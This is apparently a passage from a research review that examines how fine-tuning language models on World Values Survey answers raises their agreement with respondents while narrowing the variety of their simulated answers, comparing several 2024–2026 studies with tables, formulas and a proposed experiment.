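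Alignment rose for all six models, by between 1.7 points (Gemma 2) and 11.9 points (Mistral). Zhang and colleagues report two measures besides the diversity score, which compares answers for personas from different countries. The majority choice rate is the share of answers that match the most common human answer. Choice pool size is the average number of different options a model uses per question. The table shows each measure before and after training on all 14 countries.

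| Model | Diversity score | Majority choice rate | Choice pool size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 40.9% → 47.6% | 2.48 → 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 40.8% → 57.7% | 2.06 → 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 41.6% → 56.5% | 2.31 → 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 40.6% → 55.6% | 2.66 → 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 38.5% → 52.3% | 2.39 → 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40.2% → 54.8% | 2.64 → 1.19 |
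| Human respondents | 37.9 | 50.0% | 3.61 |

The most striking change is in choice pool size, the number of different options chosen per question. The questions offer about 3.6 options on average, and the human respondents used nearly all of them. After training, for nearly every question, Qwen2.5 gave the same answer for all 1,120 personas, including Nigerians and New Zealanders.

Leaving out the American and Australian data made little difference. Diversity still fell below 11, and it was lower than with the full data for four models and higher for two. Gemma 2 dropped to 0.5, so it had almost stopped distinguishing between personas, although its alignment had risen by only 2.2 points. The narrowing clearly does not depend on data from these two countries, but they supplied just 15 per cent of the examples, so this comparison cannot rule out an influence from Western data in general.

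The labels in the training data don't easily explain this either. On questions with four options, each option was correct in 21 to 29 per cent of the examples, so a model could not do well by always choosing the second option, for example. But these figures combine many questions, and one answer may still have dominated on any particular question.

### How severe is the loss?

Zhang and colleagues infer from the low diversity scores that a fine-tuned model has an over 90 per cent chance of giving identical answers for people from different cultures. This doesn't follow, because the diversity score gives partial credit. On a four-point scale, two neighbouring answers differ by only a third of the maximum. If 30 per cent of pairs differed by one step and the rest were identical, the average disagreement would be

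$$0.30 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.10$$

and the diversity score would be 10, with only 70 per cent of pairs identical. A score of 10 means that *at most* 90 per cent of pairs are identical. The inference is close to the truth for Gemma 2 at 0.5, but it could be well off for Llama 3 at 10.

The human score of 37.9 is also an unfair target for a model that gives only its best guess for each country. Suppose the best single answer about trust in foreigners were "trust somewhat" in seven of the 14 countries and "do not trust very much" in the other seven. A model that gave every country its best answer would differ on 49 of the 91 pairs of countries, each time by a third of the scale, and would have a diversity score of 17.9 on that question. People's answers differ more because people also disagree with others in their own country. The model's score should still not fall to zero when the countries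 differ.

### Do the models follow the majority?

According to Zhang and colleagues, the models gain alignment by anchoring their answers to the majority. As evidence, they note that the majority choice rate rises above the human reference of 49.98 per cent for nine of the 12 fine-tuned versions. Both versions of Gemma 2 and one of Qwen3 stay below it.

A model that always gave the most common human answer would score 100 per cent, while one that chose each answer as often as people did would score the same as the human reference. The highest score for any fine-tuned model is 57.7 per cent. Qwen2.5 gave practically one answer per question, but that answer matched the most common human choice only 56 per cent of the time. The models converge on single answers, but these often differ from the most common human answer.

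A question about how often people attend religious services shows both outcomes. Across the 14 countries, 39 per cent of respondents chose the last of its seven options, and most fine-tuned models moved heavily towards it. Qwen3, trained on nearly the same data but without the American and Australian responses, instead made the first option its main answer, although only 6 per cent of respondents had chosen it. If Zhang and colleagues kept the survey's order, the first option is "more than once a week" and the last is "never, practically never".

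Neither answer would suit every country. In the United States, "never" was the most common answer, given by 34.9 per cent of respondents, according to *How often do you attend religious services (Q171)*, a page in the International Household Survey Network's survey catalogue. In Cyprus, also among the 14 countries, the same page lists only 10.9 per cent for "never", and the most common answer was "only on special holy days", at 29.1 per cent. A model that always answered "never" would be wrong for nearly nine in ten Cypriot respondents.

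The best single answer also depends on the scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues discuss this question separately from the ordered ones, which suggests that they gave no credit for near misses on it. If so, the best answer is the most common one. But the options run from most to least often, so near misses could earn credit. The best answer for Americans would then be the median, "once a year", which only 5.4 per cent of them gave.

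When asked about trust in people of another nationality, nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" for every persona, even though this was a minority answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this answer is a safe choice because the options on both sides of it are popular, but "trust somewhat" would have scored higher on soft accuracy.

The models' answer fits some countries. IHSN's *Trust* shows that in China 57.2 per cent chose "do not trust very much" and 16.4 per cent "trust somewhat". A model that had learned this about China would answer differently for Chinese personas than for most others, but the fine-tuned models gave the same answer for everyone.

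### Is there a trade-off between alignment and diversity?

Zhang and colleagues call the pattern a trade-off in their paper's title. Training raised alignment and lowered diversity within each model, in all 12 cases. The smallest drop in diversity was 11 points, which is large compared with most of the alignment gains that other papers report.

It is less clear that models which gain more alignment also lose more diversity. Gemma 2 gained the least and ended with the lowest diversity of all. Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two scores across models, where −1 would mean that higher alignment always goes with lower diversity:

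| Models compared | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Six original models | −0.91 | 0.012 |
| Six trained on all countries | −0.61 | 0.195 |
| Six trained without the United States and Australia | −0.54 | 0.273 |
| Both trained groups together | −0.47 | 0.122 |
| All 18 versions | −0.93 | below 0.001 |

The correlation over all 18 versions is strong mainly because the original models form one cluster, with low alignment and high diversity, and the trained models form another. Among the trained models, no correlation is statistically significant. But with six models, only a correlation stronger than −0.81 would be significant, so this is weak evidence against a relationship.

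*Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison of models without cultural fine-tuning, found almost no relationship between alignment and diversity. It had 18 models answer 223 World Values Survey questions as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The correlation was −0.12, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.56 to 0.37. Grok 3 came close to the national majorities but gave similar answers for all five countries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers varied more by country but matched the majorities less well.

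The same comparison shows that models' answers vary less between cultures than people's do, even before cultural fine-tuning. The majority answers of the five countries had a diversity of 44.1 on this study's scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest with 36.1, and Qwen2.5 32B was lowest with 20.4. Newer models did not reliably score higher, as GPT-5.4 scored 25.1 and the older GPT-5 mini scored 31.4. Some of the models' diversity was probably noise, because random sampling alone produced scores between 7 and 15. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, cultural fine-tuning made answers that were already too uniform much more uniform.

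### Smaller losses on unseen questions

Ziaei held out questions as well as answers. The training data covered 15 questions, on subjects such as happiness, trust in neighbours, religion and divorce. The test used six others: the importance of family, whether men make better political leaders, confidence in religious institutions, confidence in the government, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and whether wife-beating is justifiable. A model therefore could not succeed by memorising one good answer for each test question.

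The personas were also more informative. Each described a person's age, sex, country and religion in about 60 words, along with how traditional they were, how much they trusted others and how active they were in their community. One described a 68-year-old Roman Catholic man from Australia who is strongly traditional, generally trusting and moderately active in community life.

Ziaei fine-tuned two models on 100,000 respondent–question pairs from 12 countries. Ziaei trained one version of Qwen 3.5 9B with SFT and another with DPO, and trained Tulu 3 70B, an open model that the research institute AI2 built on Llama 3.1, with DPO only. In each DPO pair, the preferred answer was the respondent's own, and the rejected answer was a different one that someone else had given to the same question. Ziaei also tried GRPO, with different results. All models then answered 10,000 test items without random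 sampling.

| Model | Exact match | Average error in scale steps | Wasserstein distance | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | 49.7% | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 70B after DPO | 57.9% | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% | 1.30 | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B after SFT | 52.9% | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B after DPO | 53.0% | 1.04 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Dispersion retention, the spread of a model's answers within a country divided by the spread of human answers, fell in all three cases. The fall was clearest for DPO. For SFT, the fall was only 0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 0.16. Part of this difference might come from the set-up, because the original Qwen ran through an online service and the trained versions ran on local hardware.

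The gains in accuracy look less impressive beside Ziaei's two simple rules: giving everyone the most common answer to a question (52.6 per cent correct) or the most common answer in their country (63.2 per cent). Only four of the 16 models, GPT-4o (52.8 per cent) and the three fine-tuned models in the table, beat the first rule. After 100,000 examples, Qwen was about as accurate as that rule. These results contradict Ziaei's statement that every model lies between the two rules. Ziaei also writes that fine-tuning moves models towards the second rule, which has a dispersion retention of exactly 0.

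Qwen's answers still varied from person to person, with more than 60 per cent of the human spread, so it did not reach that result by giving everyone the same answer. But this variation made it hardly any more accurate than a fixed answer would have been.

### Less spread, but a better distribution

The Wasserstein distance fell in all three cases, so the distribution of answers moved closer to the human one overall, even though it became narrower. Ziaei calls the most accurate model, Tulu 3 after DPO, the least faithful to human distributions, but it had the second-best Wasserstein distance of the 16 models.

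The two results are compatible because the Wasserstein distance depends on where the answers lie as well as how spread out they are. Suppose half of a country answers 1 on a four-point scale and the other half answers 2. A model that divides its answers equally between 3 and 4 has a dispersion retention of 1, matching the human spread, but a Wasserstein distance of 2, because every answer is two steps too high. A model that always answers 1 has a dispersion retention of 0 but a Wasserstein distance of only 0.5, and it is the better model for most purposes.

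Something similar seems to have happened with Qwen. After SFT, the share of respondents whose answers it matched rose from 9.9 to 60.6 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, and from 18.5 to 58.4 per cent on wife-beating. Much of the original spread on these questions consisted of wrong answers, so losing some of it would have done no harm.

The average also hides large differences between questions. These are Qwen's values for dispersion retention:

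| Question | Original | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of family | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Men make better political leaders | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Confidence in religious institutions | 1.17 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Confidence in the government | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Homosexuality justifiable | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Wife-beating justifiable | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.02 |

SFT narrowed the range of answers on three questions and widened it on the other three. The drop in the average comes from the question about religious institutions, where the original answers had been more varied than people's. Without that question, average retention would have risen slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68. Ziaei's results are therefore weak evidence that SFT narrows answers in general. DPO reduced the spread on five of the six questions, although on the question about wife-beating the spread fell from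 1.20 to 1.02, almost exactly the human level.

Tulu's answers to the question about wife-beating are the clearest case of collapse. After DPO, it answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents. This was correct for about 79 per cent of them but represented none of the other respondents' answers. GPT-4o did the same without fine-tuning on the survey, so DPO may not have caused it. A narrow range of answers does little harm on the importance of family, where nearly 90 per cent of people agree.

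Two of the test questions, on political leaders and homosexuality, also helped determine how the personas described people's values, which gave the models a hint about the answers. Ziaei recalculated the results without those two questions, and the pattern remained. Tulu's accuracy rose from 58.7 to 64.2 per cent, while its dispersion retention fell from 0.50 to 0.43.

A more serious limitation is the use of only six questions. Ziaei's intervals come from resampling the 71 available combinations of country and question, all of which involve those six. The intervals show that the changes on these questions are unlikely to be chance, but they probably understate how much the result would vary with different questions.

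### Where the two studies agree and differ

Together, the studies cover eight models from 4 to 70 billion parameters, two training methods, and questions that the models had and had not seen. In all 15 comparisons involving SFT or DPO, agreement with individual respondents rose and the overall measure of variety fell, so reporting only agreement would have made every run look successful.

The studies differ greatly in the size of the loss. Zhang and colleagues' models had between 46 and 82 per cent of the human diversity score before training and between 1 and 28 per cent afterwards. Ziaei's models still had at least half of the human spread after training. They also stayed above the 0.31 that Ziaei estimates for a model that always gives the average answer for each persona, although results for some African countries were much worse than Ziaei's overall average.

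The difference is partly due to what the researchers measured. Zhang and colleagues compared personas from different countries, while Ziaei compared people within a country. A model can lose one kind of variety and keep the other. For example, a model that answered according to religion and ignored nationality would still give devout and secular Australians different answers.

The experiments also trained the models differently. Zhang and colleagues' models were trained on up to 840 examples of each test question, with conflicting answers from 280 people, and could reduce their errors by learning one acceptable answer per question. Ziaei's models had not been trained on the test questions and were given descriptions of each person's values. The two studies also used different models, amounts of data and numbers of passes through the data. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so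 we can't tell which mattered most.

Only one of the studies tested whether the whole distribution of answers improved. Zhang and colleagues report no Wasserstein distance or similar score, so their models' distributions may have become better or worse. The fine-tuned models give nearly everyone the same answer on most questions, so their distributions are unlikely to be close to the human one. But the original models' distributions may also have been poor, since varied wrong answers can be further from the human distribution than a single central answer.

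### Narrow answers or narrow probabilities?

For their main results, both studies switched off random sampling and recorded only the model's most probable answer. Under this setting, even a model that has learned the exact percentage of people who choose each answer will always give the most common one, so the test cannot distinguish it from a model that puts most of its probability on a few answers.

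Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the probabilities directly and reached a much more favourable conclusion about SFT. They trained LoRA adapters for four small Gemma and Qwen models on answers to the World Values Survey and two American surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies. For the World Values Survey, they used 53 questions and a random third of the countries.

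They divided respondents into groups by characteristics such as country, age, sex and education. For each group and question, they calculated the probability that two answers drawn at random would be the same. If $q_k$ is the model's probability for option $k$ and $p_k$ is the human share, the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k q_k^2}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a higher ratio means they are too uniform. On the trust question, two randomly chosen people agree 38.7 per cent of the time. A model that always gives the same answer has an agreement rate of 100 per cent, so its ratio is 1 / 0.387, or about 2.6. For small groups, the researchers corrected the human agreement rate so that it did not count respondents as agreeing with themselves.

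The table shows the median ratio for the World Values Survey before training and with the largest training set.

| Model | Before training | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.42 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.92 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.02 | 1.01 |

The results for the American surveys were equally close to 1. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, all 12 combinations of model and survey stayed within 10 per cent of the human level. Compared with the human shares, the models put between 32 and 76 per cent of their probability on the wrong options in the median case before training, and between 6 and 11 per cent afterwards. They therefore did not reach the human level by adding random variety.

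Fine-tuning on too little data could narrow the range of a model's answers. Before training, Qwen3.5 2B's answers to the General Social Survey were about as varied as people's. The ratio of people's effective number of options to the model's was 0.99. Training on a small dataset raised this ratio to 2.22, which means the model lost more than half of its effective number of options. The variety recovered as the researchers added data.

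The good results held for respondents whose answers the researchers had kept out of training, with median ratios between 1.01 and 1.05. But the researchers held out people rather than questions, so this check doesn't show that the models would be equally well calibrated on topics that weren't in the training data. Because the ratios are medians, those for individual groups and questions could still be far from 1.

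This result contradicts the idea that fine-tuning on survey answers always erases disagreement, but it is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' measurements, because a model can have realistic probabilities and still give the same most likely answer for every persona. Their training set was well above 3,000 examples, so their models may have learned more about human disagreement than their answers showed. Zhang and colleagues would have had to record the probabilities or sample many answers to find out. In any case, their models would have seemed uniform to anyone who used them with sampling switched off.

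The explanation does not work for Ziaei's DPO models. More than 90 per cent of the models' answers stayed the same when Ziaei switched sampling on, so their probability distributions must have been narrow too.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), which did not study cultural fine-tuning, also found that training increased the variety of answers, but with a less favourable result. It compared simulated and real answers to 22 questions on everyday matters such as walking and public transport. The average variance of the answers was 0.10 for people, 0.06 for the original model and 0.09 for two fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned models were also better at predicting which questions would divide people most.

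Yet the distributions were still wrong. A model can have nearly the right variance and still misrepresent which people disagree and what they disagree about. A statistical test could tell the simulated answers from the real ones on 20 of the 22 questions for the original model, on 21 for one fine-tuned version, and on all 22 for the other. The simulated answers tended to cluster on one or two options, whereas people used the whole scale.

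## Why would fine-tuning narrow the answers?

The most likely reasons differ by training method. After SFT, much of the apparent loss of variety probably comes from asking a model for a single best guess about someone described in a few words. DPO also narrows the model's probability distribution over answers. General post-training removes a lot of variety before cultural fine-tuning starts. Zhang and colleagues propose a deeper cause, a limit on how many distinctions a network can represent, but the evidence for it is weak so far.

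### A persona leaves most of the answer open

People who fit the same persona can still disagree, so a model that makes one best guess per persona gives less varied answers than they do. If $X$ is the persona and $Y$ the answer, the variance of people's answers has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]) + \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)]$$

The first part is the difference between the average answers of people with different personas. The second is the disagreement among people who share a persona. Since the second part cannot be negative,

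$$\text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]) \le \text{Var}(Y)$$

and the two sides are equal only if the persona settles the answer completely.

Ziaei estimated the dispersion retention of such average answers at 0.31, using 462,000 World Values Survey records grouped by persona, with ages grouped by decade. The estimate ranges from 0.08 for the importance of family to 0.47 for whether homosexuality is justifiable. Squaring 0.31 gives about 0.10, so even these fairly detailed personas explain only about a tenth of the variance within a country.

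Ziaei calls this value a floor, but a model that must choose one of the options can fall below it without making a mistake. Suppose a country is split equally between two personas. In the first group, 60 per cent of people choose option 1 and the rest choose option 2, while in the second group the shares are reversed. The average answers are 1.4 and 1.6, which gives a retention of 0.2. A model that gives each group's most common answer has a retention of 1, but the same rule would give a retention of 0 if a slim majority of the second group also preferred option 1. A value below 0.31 therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored the persona, nor does a higher value prove that it used the persona well.

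Ziaei also argues that training itself drives a model towards the average, because the predictor that minimises cross-entropy converges to $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. This is true of squared error but not of cross-entropy, which is the loss in SFT. If people with a given persona choose option $k$ with frequency $p_k$ and the model gives it probability $q_k$, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k = H(p) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

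The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the people. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ measures how far the model's distribution is from theirs, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The ideal result of SFT is therefore the faithful sampler. On the question about trust in people of another nationality, a model that matches the human shares has an expected loss of 1.10. A model that puts 97 per cent on "trust somewhat" and 1 per cent on each of the other options has a loss of 2.14.

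Missing information thus explains why a model's best guesses vary less than people's answers, but not why SFT would narrow the model's probabilities. The results of Skobelev, Fithian and Han fit this account, since their models' probabilities became about as varied as human answers once the training set was large enough.

### Does sampling bring the variety back?

If the variety survives in the probabilities, drawing answers at random should reveal it. Sampling turns a model's internal score $z_k$ for each option into a probability:

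$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}}$$

At a temperature $T$ of 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest option, and at 0 the model always chooses it. Ziaei tested the two models that had learned from survey answers through DPO at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. These are the results at the two ends of the range:

| Measure | Tulu 3 70B, from 0 to 1 | Qwen 3.5 9B, from 0 to 1 |
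|---|---|---|
| Dispersion retention | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.62 → 0.65 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.55 → 0.54 | 0.73 → 0.73 |
| Answers that changed | 3.7% | 7.1% |

Some of Qwen's changes were noise, because even two runs at temperature 0 differed on 1.3 per cent of answers. Sampling did not restore the missing variety, which suggests that these two models concentrate probability on a few answers, although Ziaei did not measure the probabilities directly.

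The test left out the Qwen model trained with SFT, for which hidden variety is most plausible, and Zhang and colleagues never sampled from their models. Ziaei also did not try temperatures above 1. Higher temperatures would add variety, but they flatten the distribution of answers to every question, including questions on which nearly everyone agrees.

DPO's objective helps to explain why its probabilities are so narrow. Take two answers, $a$ and $b$, and let $P$ be the share of training pairs containing both in which $a$ is the preferred one. If training reached its optimum, the model's odds between them would be

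$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen original model and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the new model close to it. Ziaei set $\beta$ to 0.05, so the exponent is 20. If respondents' choices make $a$ the preferred answer in 60 per cent of these pairs, the odds in its favour are 1.5, and 1.5 to the power of 20 is about 3,300. A modest majority would become a near certainty. One pass through the data probably stops well short of this optimum, but it pushes the model in that direction. SFT on the same 60 to 40 split would aim for probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent.

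### How much variety had earlier training removed?

The general post-training before cultural fine-tuning may reduce the variety of answers more than the survey data do. Ziaei tested Llama 3.1 70B right after pre-training and then after each stage of its development into Tulu 3. The cultural fine-tuning in the last row started from the checkpoint after general DPO.

| Stage | Exact match | Wasserstein distance | Dispersion retention |
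|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 |
| General SFT | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| General DPO | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| DPO on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 |

General SFT lowered retention by 0.63, while DPO on survey answers lowered it by 0.14. General SFT raised accuracy by less than one point and moved the distribution of answers further from the human one. However, the pre-trained model's answers varied 22 per cent more than people's, so about a third of the spread lost was in excess of human variation.

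The prompt may account for part of the drop. The pre-trained model has no chat template, the fixed format that marks who is speaking in a conversation, so Ziaei gave it a plain text to complete. Ziaei gave the later checkpoints a chat prompt with instructions to simulate a respondent. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites earlier work in which chat templates themselves reduced variety. Giving the Tulu checkpoints the plain prompt as well would show how much of the 0.63 comes from training.

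Karouzos and colleagues found a similar drop in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training. They tested seven-billion-parameter versions on 15 kinds of task, from summarising to writing stories. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

One version was trained on reasoning examples written by just two other models, and after SFT it had lost 62 per cent of the pre-trained model's variety. A second version continued from that checkpoint with data from more sources, which reduced the loss to 38 per cent, but DPO then increased it by 23 percentage points. Both versions ended with little more than a third of the original variety. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO, kept 93 per cent of it, but they solved only 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics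 problems, while the other two solved 80 and 93 per cent.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data matter as much as the training method. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reproduces the variety in its training examples, and examples generated by two closely related models don't vary much. Survey answers come from hundreds of people who disagree, so SFT on them may not narrow a model's answers as much.

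Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than a tenth of the drop remained on one programming test, but 83 per cent remained on a test of following instructions. This filter can't be applied to questions about values, which have no correct answers. On PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested topics, the version trained on reasoning examples lost 78 per cent of its variety.

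Training on preferences can also make simulated people too alike in how they understand ordinary concepts. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) compared five pairs of seven-billion-parameter models. One model in each pair had been further trained on human or AI preferences. In one test, they asked 150 simulated people twice which colour they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "optimism". If people differ, two people's choices should be further apart than one person's two choices. On a measure of this gap, real people scored 15.8 and all the models scored far lower. Preference training lowered the models' scores by a further 0.5 on average.

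In a second test, simulated people judged which animals or politicians were most alike, and a statistical model estimated whether they shared one concept of each. Preference training reduced the probability of finding more than one concept by 0.08. Real people differed more about politicians than about animals, but the models generally did not. Murthy and colleagues also raised the temperature to as high as 2, which added less variety in the colour test than changing the prompt did. The effect of preference training did not appear in every pair of models and was sometimes reversed in Gemma. The researchers tested only small models, in English, and compared them mainly with Americans.

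General post-training explains why models start out with too little variety. It can't by itself explain the further loss that Zhang and colleagues and Ziaei measured, because the models they started with had already been through it. It could still contribute indirectly. In the DPO formula, the original model's odds are a factor in the new model's odds, so a model that already favours an answer carries that preference into cultural fine-tuning.

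### Does the network run out of room?

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in how neural networks learn. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A network whose representations of personas all lay along one direction could order them from least to most religious, for example, but could not separate them in any other way. Their hypothesis is that pre-training gives the network a low-rank structure, which leaves fine-tuning few directions to work in, so less prominent cultural information is lost.

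The idea builds on research on a general tendency towards low rank. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, found that deeper networks tend to map their inputs onto fewer effective directions, even before training. They state that they do not claim the resulting function is simple, so their result does not imply that a network will give everyone the same answer.

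Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, found that a similar tendency depends on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at every training step. They demonstrated this on image classifiers trained from scratch for 500 passes through the data. Zhang and colleagues started with models that were already trained, made one pass, and do not report using weight decay.

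They also appeal to neural collapse, in which a network's representations of all examples in a class shrink towards the class average. But Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli show in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) that, in a standard theoretical model with more than two layers or classes, the bias towards low rank stops full neural collapse across layers from being the best solution, so the two effects are not simply parts of one mechanism.

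To test their hypothesis, Zhang and colleagues looked at neurons in the feed-forward parts of each layer, which many researchers regard as a store of knowledge. For every survey question, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer, and they combined the lists for all questions. In most cases, fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons on the original model's list stayed on it after fine-tuning. Fewer neurons joined the list than left it. For most models, the new neurons numbered less than half of the original list, and for Qwen2.5 about a quarter.

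Fine-tuning therefore changed which neurons were most active and reduced their number. This is a correlation, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not a rigorous causal test. The number of active neurons is also not the same as the rank of their activity. Ten neurons that vary independently span more directions than a thousand that always rise and fall together, which span only one.

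The list could have shrunk for reasons unrelated to culture. Every training example ends with the same instruction and a one-digit answer. If the model learns to prepare a digit as soon as this format appears, the neurons involved may take up many of the 100 places for every question, which would shorten the combined list. The overlap was about as low when the training data left out the United States and Australia, which would be expected if the format mattered more than the cultural content. The shorter list could also be a result of the narrower answers rather than their cause, since a model that gives everyone the same answer needs fewer different neurons to produce it.

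Other evidence counts against a simple shortage of directions as the cause. If that were the cause, LoRA should make the narrowing worse, because it limits the rank of the changes to the weights. Yet Skobelev and colleagues reached human levels of variety with LoRA adapters. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), which compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics, reports that models trained with LoRA produced more distinct solutions to programming problems, although full fine-tuning can change the weights in many more directions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) describes rank-8 adapters trained to predict the distribution of a model's own answers. Their predictions were poor mainly when the model reasoned step by step before answering, so a small adapter can often learn a whole distribution.

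A network may not need many directions to represent cultural differences. The two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map capture most of the variation among societies on the survey questions it is based on. Even a network with only two directions available for culture could therefore give Nigerians and New Zealanders different answers.

### Does the score itself encourage narrow answers?

SFT minimises cross-entropy and never uses soft accuracy. Soft accuracy favours one central answer per persona, but it can influence an SFT model only when researchers use it to choose between methods, settings or versions of a model.

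The question about trust in people of another nationality also fits this explanation poorly. A model that had learned to exploit the score would have answered "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models settled on "do not trust very much".

The models may have followed their training data. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose training respondents with varied answers, so "do not trust very much" may have been more common among them than among the test respondents. The published human shares also exactly match a group of 26 people split 14, 7, 4 and 1, though this could be a coincidence. If the shares describe a small subgroup, "do not trust very much" may have been the best single answer for the full sample. The training shares for this question would largely settle whether the models followed their training data.

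Reinforcement learning allows a more direct test, because the reward does shape the model. Ziaei trained Qwen 3.5 9B with GRPO, using two rewards. The first gave full marks for matching the respondent's answer and penalized wrong answers more the further they were from it. The second scored each answer by its popularity in the respondent's country, relative to the most popular answer there.

| Version of Qwen 3.5 9B | Exact match | Wasserstein distance | Dispersion retention |
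|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.4% | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| Reward for matching the respondent | 38.6% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Reward for popular answers | 47.5% | 0.84 | 0.21 |

Rewarding the model for popular answers narrowed its answers more than any other training in the study. The reward was based on the human distribution, but the model was not rewarded for reproducing it. If a country's answers matched the published shares on trust, a model that always answered "trust somewhat" would receive a reward of 1 every time, while a model that sampled answers in those shares would average 0.72.

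The reward for matching respondents also favours a single answer per persona, yet it barely changed the model. Ziaei attributes this to the randomness of survey answers, which gives training no steady direction. The run also used batches of 16 samples instead of 128, which would have made the problem worse. An incentive to narrow the answers can therefore have a drastic effect, but only if training is effective enough.

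### An experiment to separate the causes

The existing results are easiest to explain if answers narrow for different reasons at different stages. General post-training reduces variety before cultural fine-tuning begins. After SFT, looking only at the model's most likely answer hides the variety that remains. DPO or a poorly chosen reward removes variety from the probabilities themselves. This explanation is still partly a guess, because no study has measured all of these effects in the same model.

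To test why fine-tuning might narrow the answers, researchers could give the same plain prompt to the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of a small open model. They would train each version on the same survey answers, once with SFT and several times with DPO at different values of $\beta$. Before and after training, they would record the probability of every option on questions kept out of the training data. They would also train a control model to give one-digit answers to arithmetic questions instead.

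| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Missing information | More detailed personas make the likeliest answers more varied |
| Decoding | Probabilities match human shares even where the likeliest answer never changes |
| General post-training | The pre-trained version keeps more variety after the same cultural fine-tuning |
| DPO's objective | Probabilities narrow under DPO, and more so at low $\beta$, but not under SFT |
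| Low-rank bias | Variety rises with the rank of the adapter, and the arithmetic control does not shrink the set of active neurons |

To test the low-rank hypothesis further, researchers would need to restore the lost neurons' original activity in the fine-tuned model. If those neurons carried the missing distinctions, the model's answers should differ between personas again, in the same directions as people's answers do.

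## Who is represented less well when the average improves, and does it always matter?

An average alignment score can rise while a model gets worse for some groups. If nine groups gain five points each and a tenth loses 20, the average still goes up by 2.5 points. Experiments with fine-tuned models have found such losses for Nigerians and elderly Chinese people, though not in every model. How much a loss of variety matters depends on the use. The same uniform answer can be a serious error in a simulated survey and good advice to a user.

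### Right about the country, wrong about its groups

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, illustrate the problem with three imaginary models that all reproduce a population's overall distribution of answers exactly. One gives every group in the population the same distribution. Another exaggerates the differences between groups, and another gets the size of the differences right but assigns them to the wrong groups. A score for the whole population would be perfect in all three cases.

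They then tested fine-tuning in the style of CultureLLM by training two adapters for each of six open models, one for Germany and one for Mexico. They asked the models about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust, none of which appeared in the training data. Their fidelity score combines how closely the model matches each group's answers, whether groups differ as much as they do in the survey, and whether the same groups resemble each other. Within Mexico, training with Mexican data improved the match with the centre of opinion by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the fidelity score fell by 0.010. The models had moved towards Mexican opinion as a whole without representing the differences among Mexicans any better.

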